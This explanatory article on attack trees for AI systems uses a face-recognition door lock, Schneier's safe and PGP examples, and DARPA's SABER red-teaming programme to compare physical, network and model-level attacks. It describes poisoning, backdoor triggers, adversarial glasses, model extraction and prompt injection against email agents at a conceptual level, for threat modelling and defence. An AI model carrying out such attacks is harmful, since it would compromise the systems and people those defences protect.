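# Attack trees for AI systems: why attacking the whole system can matter more than attacking the model

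## What there is to attack in an AI system

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could reach a harmful goal. The goal is at the top and the ways of reaching it branch out below, so an analyst can compare them by cost, required skill or likelihood of success. The method is older than today's AI but also applies to it. To draw a tree for an AI system, an analyst first has to know the system's parts. The trained model, which recognises a face or writes a reply, is one of many. It runs on an ordinary computer, gets its input from sensors or files and passes its output to other software or to machinery, and people install and maintain all of it. A face-recognition lock on an office door is a small example of a system with all these parts.

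### The parts of a face-recognition lock

*Identified and Authorized*, by Ciancaglini, Costoya and colleagues, examines four commercial devices of this type for the security company Trend Micro and describes the equipment mounted beside the door and the systems behind it.

The chain starts with the face, which changes with the light, the angle, a beard or glasses. Two captures of the same face are never identical, so no face recognition system can be certain who is in front of it, according to *Biometric recognition*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator.

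The camera photographs the face. Some devices add a second camera or an infrared one, and some run a liveness check, software that tries to tell a living person from a photograph. Trend Micro's companion article, *Exploitable Flaws Found in Facial Recognition Devices*, lists that check among the settings anyone with administrator access can change.

The picture then goes to a computer. In older installations, the camera sent it to a server elsewhere, which did the recognition and returned an answer. Newer devices do the recognition themselves, in a tablet-sized case on the wall. This saves time and network capacity and keeps pictures of employees on the premises, but moves the computer from a secure data centre to a public entrance. One of the four devices ran a 2015 version of Android with security patches no newer than April 2016, although Android had by then reached version 10.

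The model runs on the computer. Its developers trained it on example pictures instead of writing rules for telling faces apart. In a typical design, the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the software compares that list with one from a stored picture to estimate how alike the two faces are.

The stored pictures are kept in a database, either in the building or in a cloud service. To enrol a colleague, an administrator logs in to the device, enters a name and a number and has the colleague stand in front of the camera. In the product that Ciancaglini and colleagues describe in most detail, the device uploads the new record to a management server, which sends it to the devices at all the other doors. Anyone who can write to the database can therefore change whom the system accepts as an employee, even if the model never makes a mistake.

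Someone has to choose a match threshold, the likeness score at which the software treats two faces as the same and opens the door. Suppose the threshold is 0.80, so that a score of 0.83 opens the door and a score of 0.78 does not. Lowering the threshold means the system refuses fewer employees but lets in more strangers, and raising it does the reverse.

The last part is the door controller, the electronics that release an electric lock when the right signal arrives, whatever produced it. The controller may share a case with the camera and the computer or be connected to them by a cable.

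An attacker can also target the people who run and support the system. Administrators enrol and remove users, technicians service the device and update its software, and the manufacturer supplies the updates and sometimes the cloud service. *Biometric Authentication in Automatic Access Control Systems*, UK government guidance for those who design, build and operate such systems, has separate headings for administration, routine maintenance and performance monitoring.

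Some doors can also be opened without using the model. Kaminsky (2024), in *Hidden dangers of biometric authentication devices*, describes a widely sold terminal that accepts a password, a QR code or an electronic pass as well as a face. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found 24 flaws in it, and none of those Kaminsky describes is a case of the model mistaking one face for another. The researchers were studying the terminal's software and connections, so their findings are weak evidence about the model, but they do show how much else there is to examine.

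### Attackers and what they know

The model is the trained component alone. The deployed AI system is the model together with its sensors, data, software, hardware, accounts, operators and connected tools. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, points out that a model can only be as secure as the computer system that hosts it, but also that a system can fail through its model, for example when an attacker fools the model a network relies on to detect intruders.

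An attacker can interfere with a model during training or during use. In training, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce its errors on example data. During use, or deployment, the parameters normally stay fixed while the model handles new inputs. Enrolling an employee at the door counts as use because it adds a record to the database and usually doesn't change the model.

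A threat model is a description of who might attack a system, what they want and what they can reach. Which attacks deserve attention depends on it. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) call defining one the first step in making any system more secure. For example, a burglar who wants one night in the building and can reach only the outside of the door requires a very different threat model from a dismissed administrator whose password still works.

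Details of the site also affect which attack is best. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) considers a checkpoint where guards stand beside the face-recognition system. An attacker would prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which fools the guards as well, to specially printed glasses that fool only the software. If nobody is watching, the attacker can present anything to the camera.

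Threat models for AI also specify how much the attacker knows. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the usual definitions. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks lie between the two. Researchers make the strong white-box assumption to test a system against the worst attacker it could face.

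According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent black-box methods can fool a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. That is very little traffic for an online service, but it may be a serious obstacle at an office door, where each query requires a person to step up to a camera.

A model may not stay secret, however. Papernot notes that an insider can leak a black-box model, and that someone with access to a device can recover the model from its software. A wall-mounted lock that stores its own model is open to the second kind of attack.

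### The main types of attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong. The printed glasses turn the wearer's face into one.

Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker controls part of the training data and so influences what the model learns. For instance, the attacker can train the model to give a chosen answer whenever a small pattern appears in a picture. Adding a false face to the lock's database is not poisoning in this sense, because the model does not normally train on that database.

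Model stealing, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction, means working out a model's design or parameters, often from its answers to carefully chosen queries. The copy may be valuable in itself, and attackers can also use it to prepare attacks on the original. Papernot explains that they can search a substitute model for adversarial examples, which are likely to work on the original because different models tend to make many of the same errors.

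The lock contains no language model, but many newer systems do. An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email, a browser or a command line. In prompt injection, an attacker puts text where a language model will read it, to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. This is possible because the application joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into a single prompt. An agent that handles incoming email, for example, takes input from anyone who has the address.

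Organisations look for such weaknesses with the help of a red team, people whom they hire to attack their own systems.

### Why research concentrated on the model

For about a decade, much of the academic work on attacking AI studied how a model on its own responds to very small changes in an image's pixels. Attacks on spam filters came earlier, but the interest in images grew out of a surprising 2013 result. Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that a neural network classified correctly and changed them so slightly that people typically could see no difference, but the network gave the altered pictures different labels.

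The test that followed from this has a precise form. Take an image x with the correct label y. The attacker may add a change δ, as long as its size stays within a limit ε, and looks for the change that does the most harm:

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here L, the loss, measures how wrong the model's answer is. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255 as an example of the limit, so no pixel value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, or about 3 per cent. The researcher repeats the search for every image in a test set, and the share that the model still classifies correctly is its robust accuracy.

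Scientists liked this partly because, as Rando and colleagues mention, the goal was clear, the models were relatively simple and success was straightforward to measure. Images also suit the mathematics because, as Vassilev and colleagues observe, pixel values vary continuously. An attacker can therefore calculate directly which way to nudge each pixel, whereas text changes in whole words or characters.

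Researchers limit how much an attacker may change a picture because an attacker without a limit could replace it with another and beat any defence. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that white-box access permits the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measure of a defence. Researchers published their models openly, which made white-box testing practical and let others check the results. Nobody can build a comparable benchmark from one company's passwords, cabling and maintenance contracts.

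The division of labour between fields probably played a part too. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning and leave attacks on the surrounding platforms to conventional cybersecurity. They count more than 11,000 papers within that scope alone on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024.

The standard test resembles few real attacks. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a product or service that an attacker could only attack by making a change no human could detect, and they found no compelling example. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The test's measure of the size of a change is also a poor guide to what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change, but for most images it is a large one by the formula.

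Evtimov and colleagues came to a similar view after examining Microsoft machine-learning systems that had millions of users. They had full access to the systems and found that vulnerabilities often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. Testing any one model would miss these vulnerabilities. They do not name the systems or give counts, so this is the informed judgement of insiders and does not establish how common such flaws are elsewhere.

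The pixel test is still useful, because an attacker who is free to make large changes can also make small ones. A model that fails the test is therefore not safe from that attacker either. Rando and colleagues describe passing it as necessary but not sufficient for robustness, and they judge the problem still largely unsolved. Gilmer and colleagues had already counted 18 proposed defences that later work showed to be weaker than first reported.

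By 2025 the field had turned to language models, where a successful attack is harder to define because people can disagree about whether a reply is harmful, but rarely about whether a picture shows a cat. Schwinn and colleagues respond by asking for narrower problems that different laboratories can measure in the same way. Evtimov and colleagues want researchers to study whole systems. Both requests are reasonable, but the first would narrow the research while the second would broaden it, and the second calls for a way to compare very different kinds of attack.

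The best-known argument for looking at the whole system is Bruce Schneier's essay *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (IEEE Computer, May 2020). Schneier, a security technologist, claims that most attacks on machine learning systems will not target the model, because the ordinary software, computers and networks around it are easier to break into. He adds that as the science of protecting models improves, the surrounding software will be the weakest link. Later sections examine counterexamples to his claim, chiefly AI agents that read text from strangers.

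## How an attack tree is drawn and calculated

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999), published two decades before the 2020 essay, describes a way to compare very different kinds of attack. It explains the method with the example of a safe, whose tree is small enough to check by hand. Attack trees resemble fault trees, which engineers use to work out how accidental failures combine, but attack trees describe the deliberate choices of an attacker.

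### Drawing the tree

The root of the tree is the attacker's goal, opening the safe. An attacker can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for someone to install it badly so that it opens easily later. Any one of these is enough, so the root is an OR node.

Learning the combination is also an OR node. The attacker can find it written down or get it by bribing, threatening or blackmailing someone who knows it. Eavesdropping might also work, but the attacker must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it, so eavesdropping is an AND node. The leaves are the actions that the analyst does not break down further, and this tree has nine.

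The analyst decides how far to break down an attack. Listening to the conversation, for example, could have its own tree, with hiding a microphone and sitting at the next table as separate branches.

Schneier advises listing the attacker's possible goals, making a tree for each and adding every attack that comes to mind. Someone else then looks for more attacks, and the rounds of additions may take months. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, suggests first-level headings such as physical access, subverting the software and subverting a person. Shostack also recommends marking attacks that a defence already prevents, instead of deleting them, so that later readers can see that someone considered them.

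Analysts often write larger trees as indented outlines, which take less work than diagrams but can hide the difference between AND and OR. Shostack gives the example of an attack on voting equipment with two entries beneath it, gathering knowledge and gaining insider access. The attacker needs both, but a bare outline doesn't show this. An analyst who mistook the entries for alternatives would calculate the attack's cost as that of the cheaper entry instead of the sum of both.

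### From the leaves to the root

The calculation starts at the leaves and works upwards. In the simplest version, the analyst marks each leaf as possible or impossible for a given attacker, ideally after researching the actual safe. An OR node is possible if at least one of its branches is possible, and an AND node only if all of them are. In Schneier's example, the attacker can listen to a conversation but cannot get the owner to state the combination, so eavesdropping is impossible. The only possible attacks are cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

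Most attacks are possible at some price, so costs usually tell the analyst more. There are two rules:

- An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch.
- An AND node costs the sum of its branches.

Here is the safe with a cost at every node. An asterisk marks a leaf that requires special equipment.

- Open the safe (OR): $10,000
  - Cut it open: $10,000 *
  - Pick the lock: $30,000 *
  - Have it badly installed: $100,000
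  - Learn the combination (OR): $20,000
    - Find it written down: $75,000
    - Get it from someone who knows it (OR): $20,000
      - Bribe that person: $20,000
      - Threaten that person: $60,000
      - Blackmail that person: $100,000
      - Eavesdrop (AND): $60,000
        - Listen to a conversation: $20,000 *
        - Get the owner to say the combination: $40,000

Eavesdropping costs $60,000 ($20,000 plus $40,000). The cheapest way to get the combination from someone is the $20,000 bribe, which is also cheaper than finding it written down, so learning the combination costs $20,000. Cutting the safe open costs only $10,000, which becomes the value of the root.

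All the prices are invented. Most come from Schneier's 1998 US patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures*. The patent reverses the prices of the bribe and the threat, and the list uses the 1999 article's prices for those two.

### Filters and countermeasures

To find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment, an analyst can give every leaf with an asterisk an infinite cost and recalculate the tree. An AND node with an infinite branch also becomes infinite, while an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest remaining branch. This rules out cutting, lock-picking and eavesdropping, and raises the cost at the root to $20,000, the price of the bribe.

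Schneier then considers a countermeasure, raising the pay of the person who knows the combination so that a bribe is less tempting. Suppose the bribe now costs $80,000. The root rises to $60,000, because the attacker can switch to threats. The raise has added $60,000 to the price of a bribe but only $40,000 to the price of opening the safe. It achieves nothing against an attacker who can get cutting equipment, because the root stays at $10,000.

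The right filter therefore depends on the threat model. Schneier's example attackers are organised criminals, who can afford expensive attacks and will risk prison, and bored graduate students studying the system, who usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone.

Schneier also filters by price. If the contents of the safe are worth $100,000, the owner may decide to consider only attacks that cost less than that. Filtering by price takes more care than filtering by equipment because the limit applies to the whole attack. Suppose an attack requires a $60,000 step and either a $30,000 step or another $60,000 step. Every node in that tree is below the limit, including the AND node at $90,000. But an attacker who chooses the more expensive option pays $120,000, so the analyst has to check the total for each complete attack.

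### Reading an encrypted email

Schneier's larger example is PGP, or Pretty Good Privacy, a program for encrypting email. It encrypts the message with a cipher named IDEA, then encrypts the message's key with another cipher, RSA. Only the recipient's private key can decrypt the message's key. The recipient keeps the private key in an encrypted file that opens with a passphrase.

The goal at the root is to read a message encrypted with PGP. The patent gives these illustrative prices for some of the ways to do so:

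| Way to read the message | Cost |
|---|---|
| Take the private key from the memory of the recipient's computer | $20,000 |
| Take the message's own key from the memory of either computer | $25,000 |
| Copy the private key file ($10,000) and guess the passphrase ($20,000) | $30,000 |
| Trick the sender into using a key the attacker knows | $50,000 |
| Break IDEA | $100 million |
| Break RSA | $100 million |

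Breaking either cipher costs 5,000 times as much as the cheapest attack. The patent lists $25,000 at the root, but its rule for OR nodes gives $20,000. Schneier concludes that the length of the RSA key, which people were then debating, hardly affects the security of the email. Making the key longer is like planting a huge stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way around would protect more.

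Schneier's later essay, *PGP's Vulnerabilities Reveal the Truth about Security*, explains why. PGP protects a message in transit but not the computer at either end. A program that records keystrokes can capture the passphrase, and an attacker may find a printed copy of the email in the rubbish.

The ciphers still matter, because their strength makes the other attacks look cheap. The patent shows this by removing every attack that intrudes on the users or their computers. Guessing the passphrase is not intrusive, but an AND node pairs it with obtaining the private key file, which is. With that pair and the other cheap attacks removed, the cost at the root rises to $100 million. For an attacker who can only collect encrypted messages and work on them elsewhere, breaking a cipher is the cheapest attack left.

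A tree can also become a branch of a bigger one. Schneier attaches the PGP tree to a tree for reading a message sent between two Windows computers. The safe tree can be attached too, since someone might keep a printout of the message in a safe. Whoever calculates the bigger tree needs only the root value of each smaller one, so they don't have to be an expert on both ciphers and safes.

### Probabilities

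Costs are only one kind of leaf value. If each leaf has a probability of success, written p₁, p₂ and so on, and the branches are independent, the rules are:

AND node: p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR node: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The rule for OR works by calculating the chance that every branch fails and subtracting it from 1.

In the patent's version of the safe, cutting has an 80 per cent chance of success and picking the lock has a 70 per cent chance. The patent proposes adding probabilities at an OR node, but here that would give 150 per cent. The chance that both fail is 0.2 × 0.3, or 6 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 94 per cent. With all nine leaves included, the probability at the root is about 98 per cent.

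That figure assumes that every attack is tried, whether by one attacker or by several between them. An attacker with only one attempt will presumably choose the attack most likely to succeed, cutting, which works 80 per cent of the time. To calculate this, the analyst gives each OR node the value of the branch most likely to succeed. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022) treats the probability of the best attack and the total probability as separate measures. The two are close when one branch is much more likely to succeed than the others. In the paper's example of a thief who wants a PIN code, stealing the notebook that contains it has a 7 per cent chance of success and attacking the encryption has less than 1 per cent, so the total is just under 8 per cent.

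Real attackers may not know which attack is best. The patent also assigns probabilities to what a given attacker will attempt, such as a 30 per cent chance of cutting and a 15 per cent chance of tampering with the installation. These must add up to 100 per cent at each OR node because the attacker makes one choice there. Multiplying each attack's chance of being chosen by its chance of success, and adding the results, gives about 53 per cent for the safe. The same tree has produced 98, 80 and 53 per cent, each correct for a different attacker. A probability at the root means little unless the analyst also states how many attempts the attacker makes and how the attacker chooses.

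Independence is a strong assumption too. Bribery and threats both fail if the only person who knows the combination is abroad, so trying both adds less than the formula suggests. If two branches always succeed or fail together, trying both is no better than trying one. For two branches A and B that are not independent, the rules become:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

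The analyst then has to estimate how the branches affect one another as well as how likely each is to succeed.

### What a tree means

Schneier described attack trees informally. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defined them precisely enough to determine when two trees are equivalent and which quantities an analyst can validly calculate from the bottom up.

In their account, a tree represents a set of bundles of actions, and carrying out every action in any one bundle achieves the goal. The bundles are built up from the leaves, each of which is a bundle of one action. An OR node has all the bundles from its branches. Each bundle at an AND node combines one bundle from every branch, and the node has a bundle for every possible combination. The tree for the safe has eight bundles. Seven contain a single action, and the eighth contains the two parts of eavesdropping.

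This process removes the analyst's grouping of the actions. For example, someone who wants to watch a victim type a password has to approach the victim, make small talk and observe the keystrokes. One analyst may put the first two actions under a heading such as "prepare victim", while another lists all three together. Both trees contain the same single bundle, so they should have the same cost.

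The tree also doesn't show the order of the actions. For attacks in which order matters, later researchers added a third type of node, the sequential AND, whose branches must succeed in order from left to right.

Listing every bundle can take a very long time in a big tree. Calculating from the bottom up avoids the list, but it is only valid if it gives the same answer as the list would. Mauw and Oostdijk worked out a condition that guarantees this. Write ▽ for the operation at OR nodes and △ for the operation at AND nodes. The order and grouping of the values must not affect the result of either operation, and the two must fit together like this:

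x △ (y ▽ z) = (x △ y) ▽ (x △ z)

For costs, ▽ means taking the smaller value and △ means adding. Suppose a first step costs 20 and the attacker then chooses between steps costing 40 and 70. On the left side, the analyst picks the cheaper step and then adds, which gives 20 + 40 = 60. On the right side, the analyst adds first and then takes the smaller of 60 and 90, which is also 60, so the order doesn't change the result.

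Several other useful quantities meet the condition:

| Quantity | At an OR node | At an AND node |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | smallest value | sum |
| Least skill an attacker needs | smallest value | largest value |
| Greatest damage | largest value | sum |
| Chance of the likeliest attack | largest value | product |

The total probability of success does not meet this condition. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues point out that analysts can still calculate the probability from the bottom up if they use the right rule for OR nodes.

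Mauw and Oostdijk also give an example of a quantity that looks reasonable but fails, the cost of defending against every attack. A defender can stop one bundle by blocking whichever of its actions costs least to block, and the total adds up these costs for all the bundles. This fails because calculating the total from the bottom of the tree up can give a different answer from calculating it from the list of bundles. Suppose a burglar can enter a building by stealing the key, forcing the lock or picking the lock, and then opening the door. Barring the door costs 5, and preventing each of the other three actions costs 2. The bottom-up calculation gives 5, because barring the door costs less than the 6 needed to prevent all three other actions. The list of bundles gives 6, because each of the three bundles costs 2 to stop.

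The sensible answer here is 5, because one bar across the door stops all three bundles and the defender pays for it once. The sum over bundles leaves out this saving because it treats each bundle separately. Attackers can make the same kind of saving, and in that case the bottom-up calculation is wrong.

### When one action serves two branches

Suppose an attacker wants to change a record without leaving a trace. This goal is an AND node with two branches, changing the record and switching off the log. Both require the same password, which costs 10 to steal. Changing the record then costs 2 more, and switching off the log costs 3 more.

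Adding up from the leaves gives 12 for the first branch and 13 for the second, a total of 25. But the attacker steals the password only once, so the actual cost is 10 + 2 + 3 = 15. If an administrator would do the whole job for a bribe of 20, counting the password twice would make the bribe look like the cheapest attack, and the defender might prepare for the wrong one.

Such sharing is common in computer systems because one account often has many permissions. For example, an administrator's login for the face-recognition lock lets someone enrol a new face and also change the liveness check's settings.

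Mauw and Oostdijk's definition does not prevent the error, because it allows an action to appear in a bundle more than once and counts each appearance. That is correct for a single-use code, which the attacker would have to steal twice, but wrong for a password that keeps working. They note that bundles without repeats would require a further condition, x △ x = x. Addition does not meet this condition, since 10 + 10 is not 10, but taking the largest value does. So an analyst can still use the simple method to calculate the least skill an attacker needs, since stealing the same password twice takes no more skill than stealing it once.

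Calculating the tree as usual and then removing any action that appears twice works for the password, but not in general. Consider an AND node with two branches. The attacker can complete one branch with action A or action B, and the other with action B or action C. A and C cost 3 each, and B costs 4. The usual calculation finds the cheapest action for each branch separately, so it picks A and C, for a total of 6. No action appears twice, so there is nothing to remove, but B alone would complete both branches for 4.

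To find the true minimum cost, the analyst has to consider combinations of actions across the whole tree. This is manageable if only a few actions are shared. For each combination of shared actions the attacker might choose, the analyst sets the leaves of the chosen actions to zero and those of the other shared actions to infinity, calculates the tree as usual, and adds each chosen action's cost once. The lowest total is the minimum. In the password example, the attack is impossible without the password. Stealing it costs 10 and the rest of the tree costs 5, for a total of 15. The number of calculations doubles with each shared action, so ten shared actions require 1,024 and thirty require more than a billion.

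No fast method is likely to work for every tree. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding the successful attack with the fewest actions is NP-hard when branches share actions, even if the tree has only AND and OR nodes. If a problem is NP-hard, a method that always solved it quickly would also lead to fast solutions for a huge family of other problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists. *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes (with Appendix)* (2025) describes the same difficulty for trees that include the defender's measures.

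This limit applies to the worst cases, and many practical trees are much easier. Both papers use binary decision diagrams, which are flowcharts that decide one action at a time. In the password example, the chart begins with whether the attacker steals the password. If not, the attack fails. If so, this adds 10 to the total cost, and the chart moves on to the record, which costs 2, and then the log, which costs 3. The lowest-cost successful path totals 15 and includes the password only once. The chart merges paths that lead to the same remaining decisions, which can save a lot of work.

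A computer can find the cheapest path by visiting each point in the chart once. In the worst case, the chart's size grows exponentially with the number of leaves, but Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues say that such charts are usually compact in practice. They also recommend that if a branch shares no actions with the rest of the tree, the analyst calculate it separately and replace it with a single leaf that has the resulting value. The slower method is then necessary only for the parts where actions are shared.

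## Sorting the routes into an AI system: physical, network and model-level

An AI system has more parts than a safe and can cause several kinds of harm, so the analyst builds the attack tree in stages. The analyst chooses one harm, draws how data moves through the system, marks where the level of trust changes, and works out what an attacker could access or alter at each of those places.

### From a system to a tree

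An attack tree starts with the harm, which is its root. At the office door, the obvious harm is that a stranger gets in, but a thief might instead want the stored pictures of employees, and a saboteur might want to lock everyone out. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Microsoft's guidance for security reviews (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), covers the saboteur's goal with the question of what it would take to make the model deny access to legitimate users. Each harm needs its own tree. Glasses that fool the camera are a branch of the tree for getting in, but they wouldn't help a thief steal the pictures.

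The next step is to draw the system. For the lock, the drawing shows the picture's path from the camera to the door controller, as well as the enrolments and updates that reach the device from elsewhere. It should also include the manufacturer's training data, which was used before anyone installed the lock but still affects whom the model recognises.

The analyst then marks the trust boundaries, the places where one part of the system relies on something that a less trusted person or part could have changed. The lock has at least five:

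| Trust boundary | What an attacker could touch there |
|---|---|
| Street to camera | The face, photograph or object in view |
| Login screen to administrator functions | Passwords, and the people who know them |
| Management server to door devices | Records on their way to every door |
| Manufacturer to device | Updates, and the data that trained the model |
| Device to door controller | The cable that carries the signal to open |

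Developers easily overlook the boundary around training data. Marshall and colleagues advise them to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the data and its supplier. Reviewers should ask who can contribute data, whether the model trains on material from users, and whether it returns raw confidence scores that an outsider could record and use to copy the model. In 2019 Marshall and colleagues considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning, because developers relied on unvetted public data and had no standard way to detect tampering.

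Embrace The Red's *Threat modeling a machine learning system*, a post on a security blog, works through such a review for Husky AI, a small online service that recognises pictures of huskies. A Microsoft tool proposed 96 threats from the drawing, many of them repetitive, and the blogger picked nine to try as attacks. Someone who can only submit pictures could try just three of these. The other six involve the stored model, the training pictures, the developer's working files or outside software libraries. The blogger chose the nine for their interest to machine learning, so the proportion doesn't show what real attackers do.

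The fuller list also includes uploading many wrongly labelled pictures to spoil the training. This attack cannot work at present because Husky AI does not learn from its users' pictures, but it is worth keeping on the list because the developer could change that.

### Sorting by access

The blog post classifies threats with STRIDE, a Microsoft scheme named after the initials of its six categories: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Most of the threats fit easily. The exception is submitting altered pictures until one fools the model, which the main text calls spoofing and the appendix lists as tampering.

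STRIDE describes what an attack does to the system. To compare attacks by cost, an analyst needs to know what the attacker must first obtain, since that is usually what takes the money, time and risk. The sorting rule is therefore to classify a route by what the attacker must get access to, whichever part of the system fails in the end:

- A physical route needs access to the place, the objects, the sensors or the hardware.
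- A network route goes through computers, accounts, software or suppliers, and may involve deceiving the people who run them.
- A model-level route uses only the inputs, queries or openly collected training data that the model is meant to accept.

Data poisoning shows why the rule is necessary. Suppose a company trains a model on pictures from the open web. One attacker takes a model-level route, publishing misleading pictures on an ordinary website and hoping the company collects them. Another takes a network route, breaking into the company's database and planting the same pictures there. The two damaged models may be identical, but only the second attacker needed access to a private computer. The routes also call for different defences, since better passwords would not have kept out the first attacker's pictures, which the company collected itself.

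Marshall and colleagues give an example that falls between these two. A company collects data on oil futures from a trusted website, and an attacker breaks into that website and changes the figures. The attacker hasn't touched the company's own computers, and the company is collecting public data as it intended. Under the rule this is still a network route, because the attacker had to break into a supplier.

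If analysts sorted attacks by the part that fails, all these cases would count as attacks on the model. That could make Schneier's claim that most attacks will go around the model look false, because every break-in that ends with a corrupted model would count against it. Sorting by access avoids this problem, though it does not settle whether Schneier is right.

Some borderline cases need judgement. A sticker on a road sign is physical, because the attacker has to reach the sign. Printed glasses worn at the office door are model-level, because the camera is meant to look at whoever walks up, and the attacker touches nothing except the glasses. A picture file built to crash the software that opens it is a network route, even if it arrives through the normal upload page, because it exploits a flaw in ordinary software and may never reach the model.

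The labels "physical", "network" and "model-level" are useful for sorting the branches of a single attack tree, but they are a poor way to divide work between teams. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that a red team fails to imitate real attackers if it tests only the AI parts or only the ordinary software, because attackers don't limit themselves to one or the other.

### DARPA's SABER programme

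DARPA, the US military's research agency, is trying to build a red team that works across these boundaries. Its call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), describes a 24-month programme to attack self-driving ground vehicles and drones under realistic conditions. The team will combine physical techniques, adversarial AI, cyber attacks and electronic warfare, which uses directed emissions such as radio signals to disrupt or mislead sensors. Nathaniel Bastian, the programme's manager, complains in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that the field has been "overly focused on the model".

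According to DARPA, earlier experiments often gave researchers the model's parameters and complete control over its inputs, so they didn't have to work out how to get access. In its SABER program, the red team starts without passwords, planted backdoors or a copy of the model. The experiments will also compare different levels of access, including white-box and black-box, according to DARPA's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* for bidders (2025).

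Bastian (2025), in slides with the same title as the call, numbers eight points of attack on a typical battlefield system's pipeline, which runs from the sensors that gather training data to the model in use. The last column below applies the sorting rule and is not part of DARPA's scheme.

| Point | What the attacker does | Route |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changes the surroundings to poison the training data | Physical |
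| 2 | Manipulates the sensors directly | Physical or network |
| 3 | Corrupts the feed from the sensors to the data store | Physical or network |
| 4 | Enters the database and poisons the data | Network |
| 5 | Poisons the model itself | Network |
| 6 | Degrades the feed that the model receives in use | Physical or network |
| 7 | Probes the model for information about it or its training data | Model-level |
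| 8 | Presents a backdoor trigger or an adversarial patch | Physical or model-level |

Points 1, 4 and 5 are all poisoning, but the attacker at point 1 rearranges a landscape, while those at points 4 and 5 break into computers. Half of the points have two possible routes because the diagram shows where an attack takes effect, not how the attacker gets there. For example, an attacker can corrupt a camera's pictures by dazzling the lens or by breaking into the camera's software. An adversarial patch, a printed pattern designed to make the model err, is physical if someone has to plant it on guarded ground but model-level if the attacker wears it past the camera.

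A diagram of this type also doesn't show which attacks depend on one another. At point 8, the patch can work alone, but a backdoor trigger works only if someone has already planted the backdoor, for instance by poisoning the data at point 4. In a tree, the trigger therefore belongs under an AND node, together with an OR node for the ways of planting the backdoor. DARPA calls a sequence of steps like this an AI kill chain. Each kill chain is one complete route, and a tree lets the analyst compare many of them.

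Bastian defines the programme's scope with a table that crosses the means of attack with its effect:

| | By cyber or electronic means | By AI means |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the AI | In scope: cyber or electronic attacks on AI-enabled systems | In scope: AI-informed attacks on AI-enabled systems |
| Cyber or electronic effect | Out of scope: traditional attacks | Out of scope: traditional attacks assisted by AI |

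In DARPA's examples, breaking in to change the model's parameters so that the vehicle steers wrongly is in scope, but taking over the steering without touching the AI is not, however well it works.

That restriction makes sense for a programme about weaknesses specific to AI, but it limits what SABER can show about an attacker's easiest route. If the easiest way to stop a vehicle is to interfere directly with its steering, the exercises will not measure it. They can show which route to the AI is easiest, but not whether an attack that bypasses the AI would be easier.

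The planned exercises do at least measure cost. The first concerns a ground vehicle whose average speed the red team tries to reduce, and the second a drone whose missions the team tries to make fail. DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness as:

1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the three weights θ add up to 1. A higher score means a more effective attack. In an invented example with equal weights, an attack that leaves the vehicle at 60 per cent of its normal speed, with T at 0.2 and C at 0.1, scores about 3.3. Another that cuts the speed to 10 per cent of normal, with T at 0.5 and C at 0.6, scores only 2.5. A cheap, quick attack can therefore score higher than a far more damaging one, so the score may not suit a commander who needs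 to know whether the vehicle will arrive.

DARPA planned to start in November 2025, which would put the first exercise between March and November 2026, but the work may have begun later. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported a $3.9 million contract in February, and the software company Kitware (2026) announced a $4 million contract in May for physical-world attacks and field tests. No exercise results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Detailed results may never be released, since the exercises require security clearances and DARPA must approve any publication. SABER is evidence that a major military agency considers the whole pipeline worth attacking, but it has not yet produced public figures on which route works best.

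### The tree for the face-recognition lock

The office door is simple enough to outline completely. The goal is to enter without permission, and the lock in this example has a liveness check.

- Enter without permission (OR)
  - Physical: follow an employee in
  - Network: add a false employee (AND)
    - Obtain an administrator's password
    - Enrol a new face
  - Model-level: pass for a real employee (AND)
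    - Obtain a similar model
    - Make glasses that fool it
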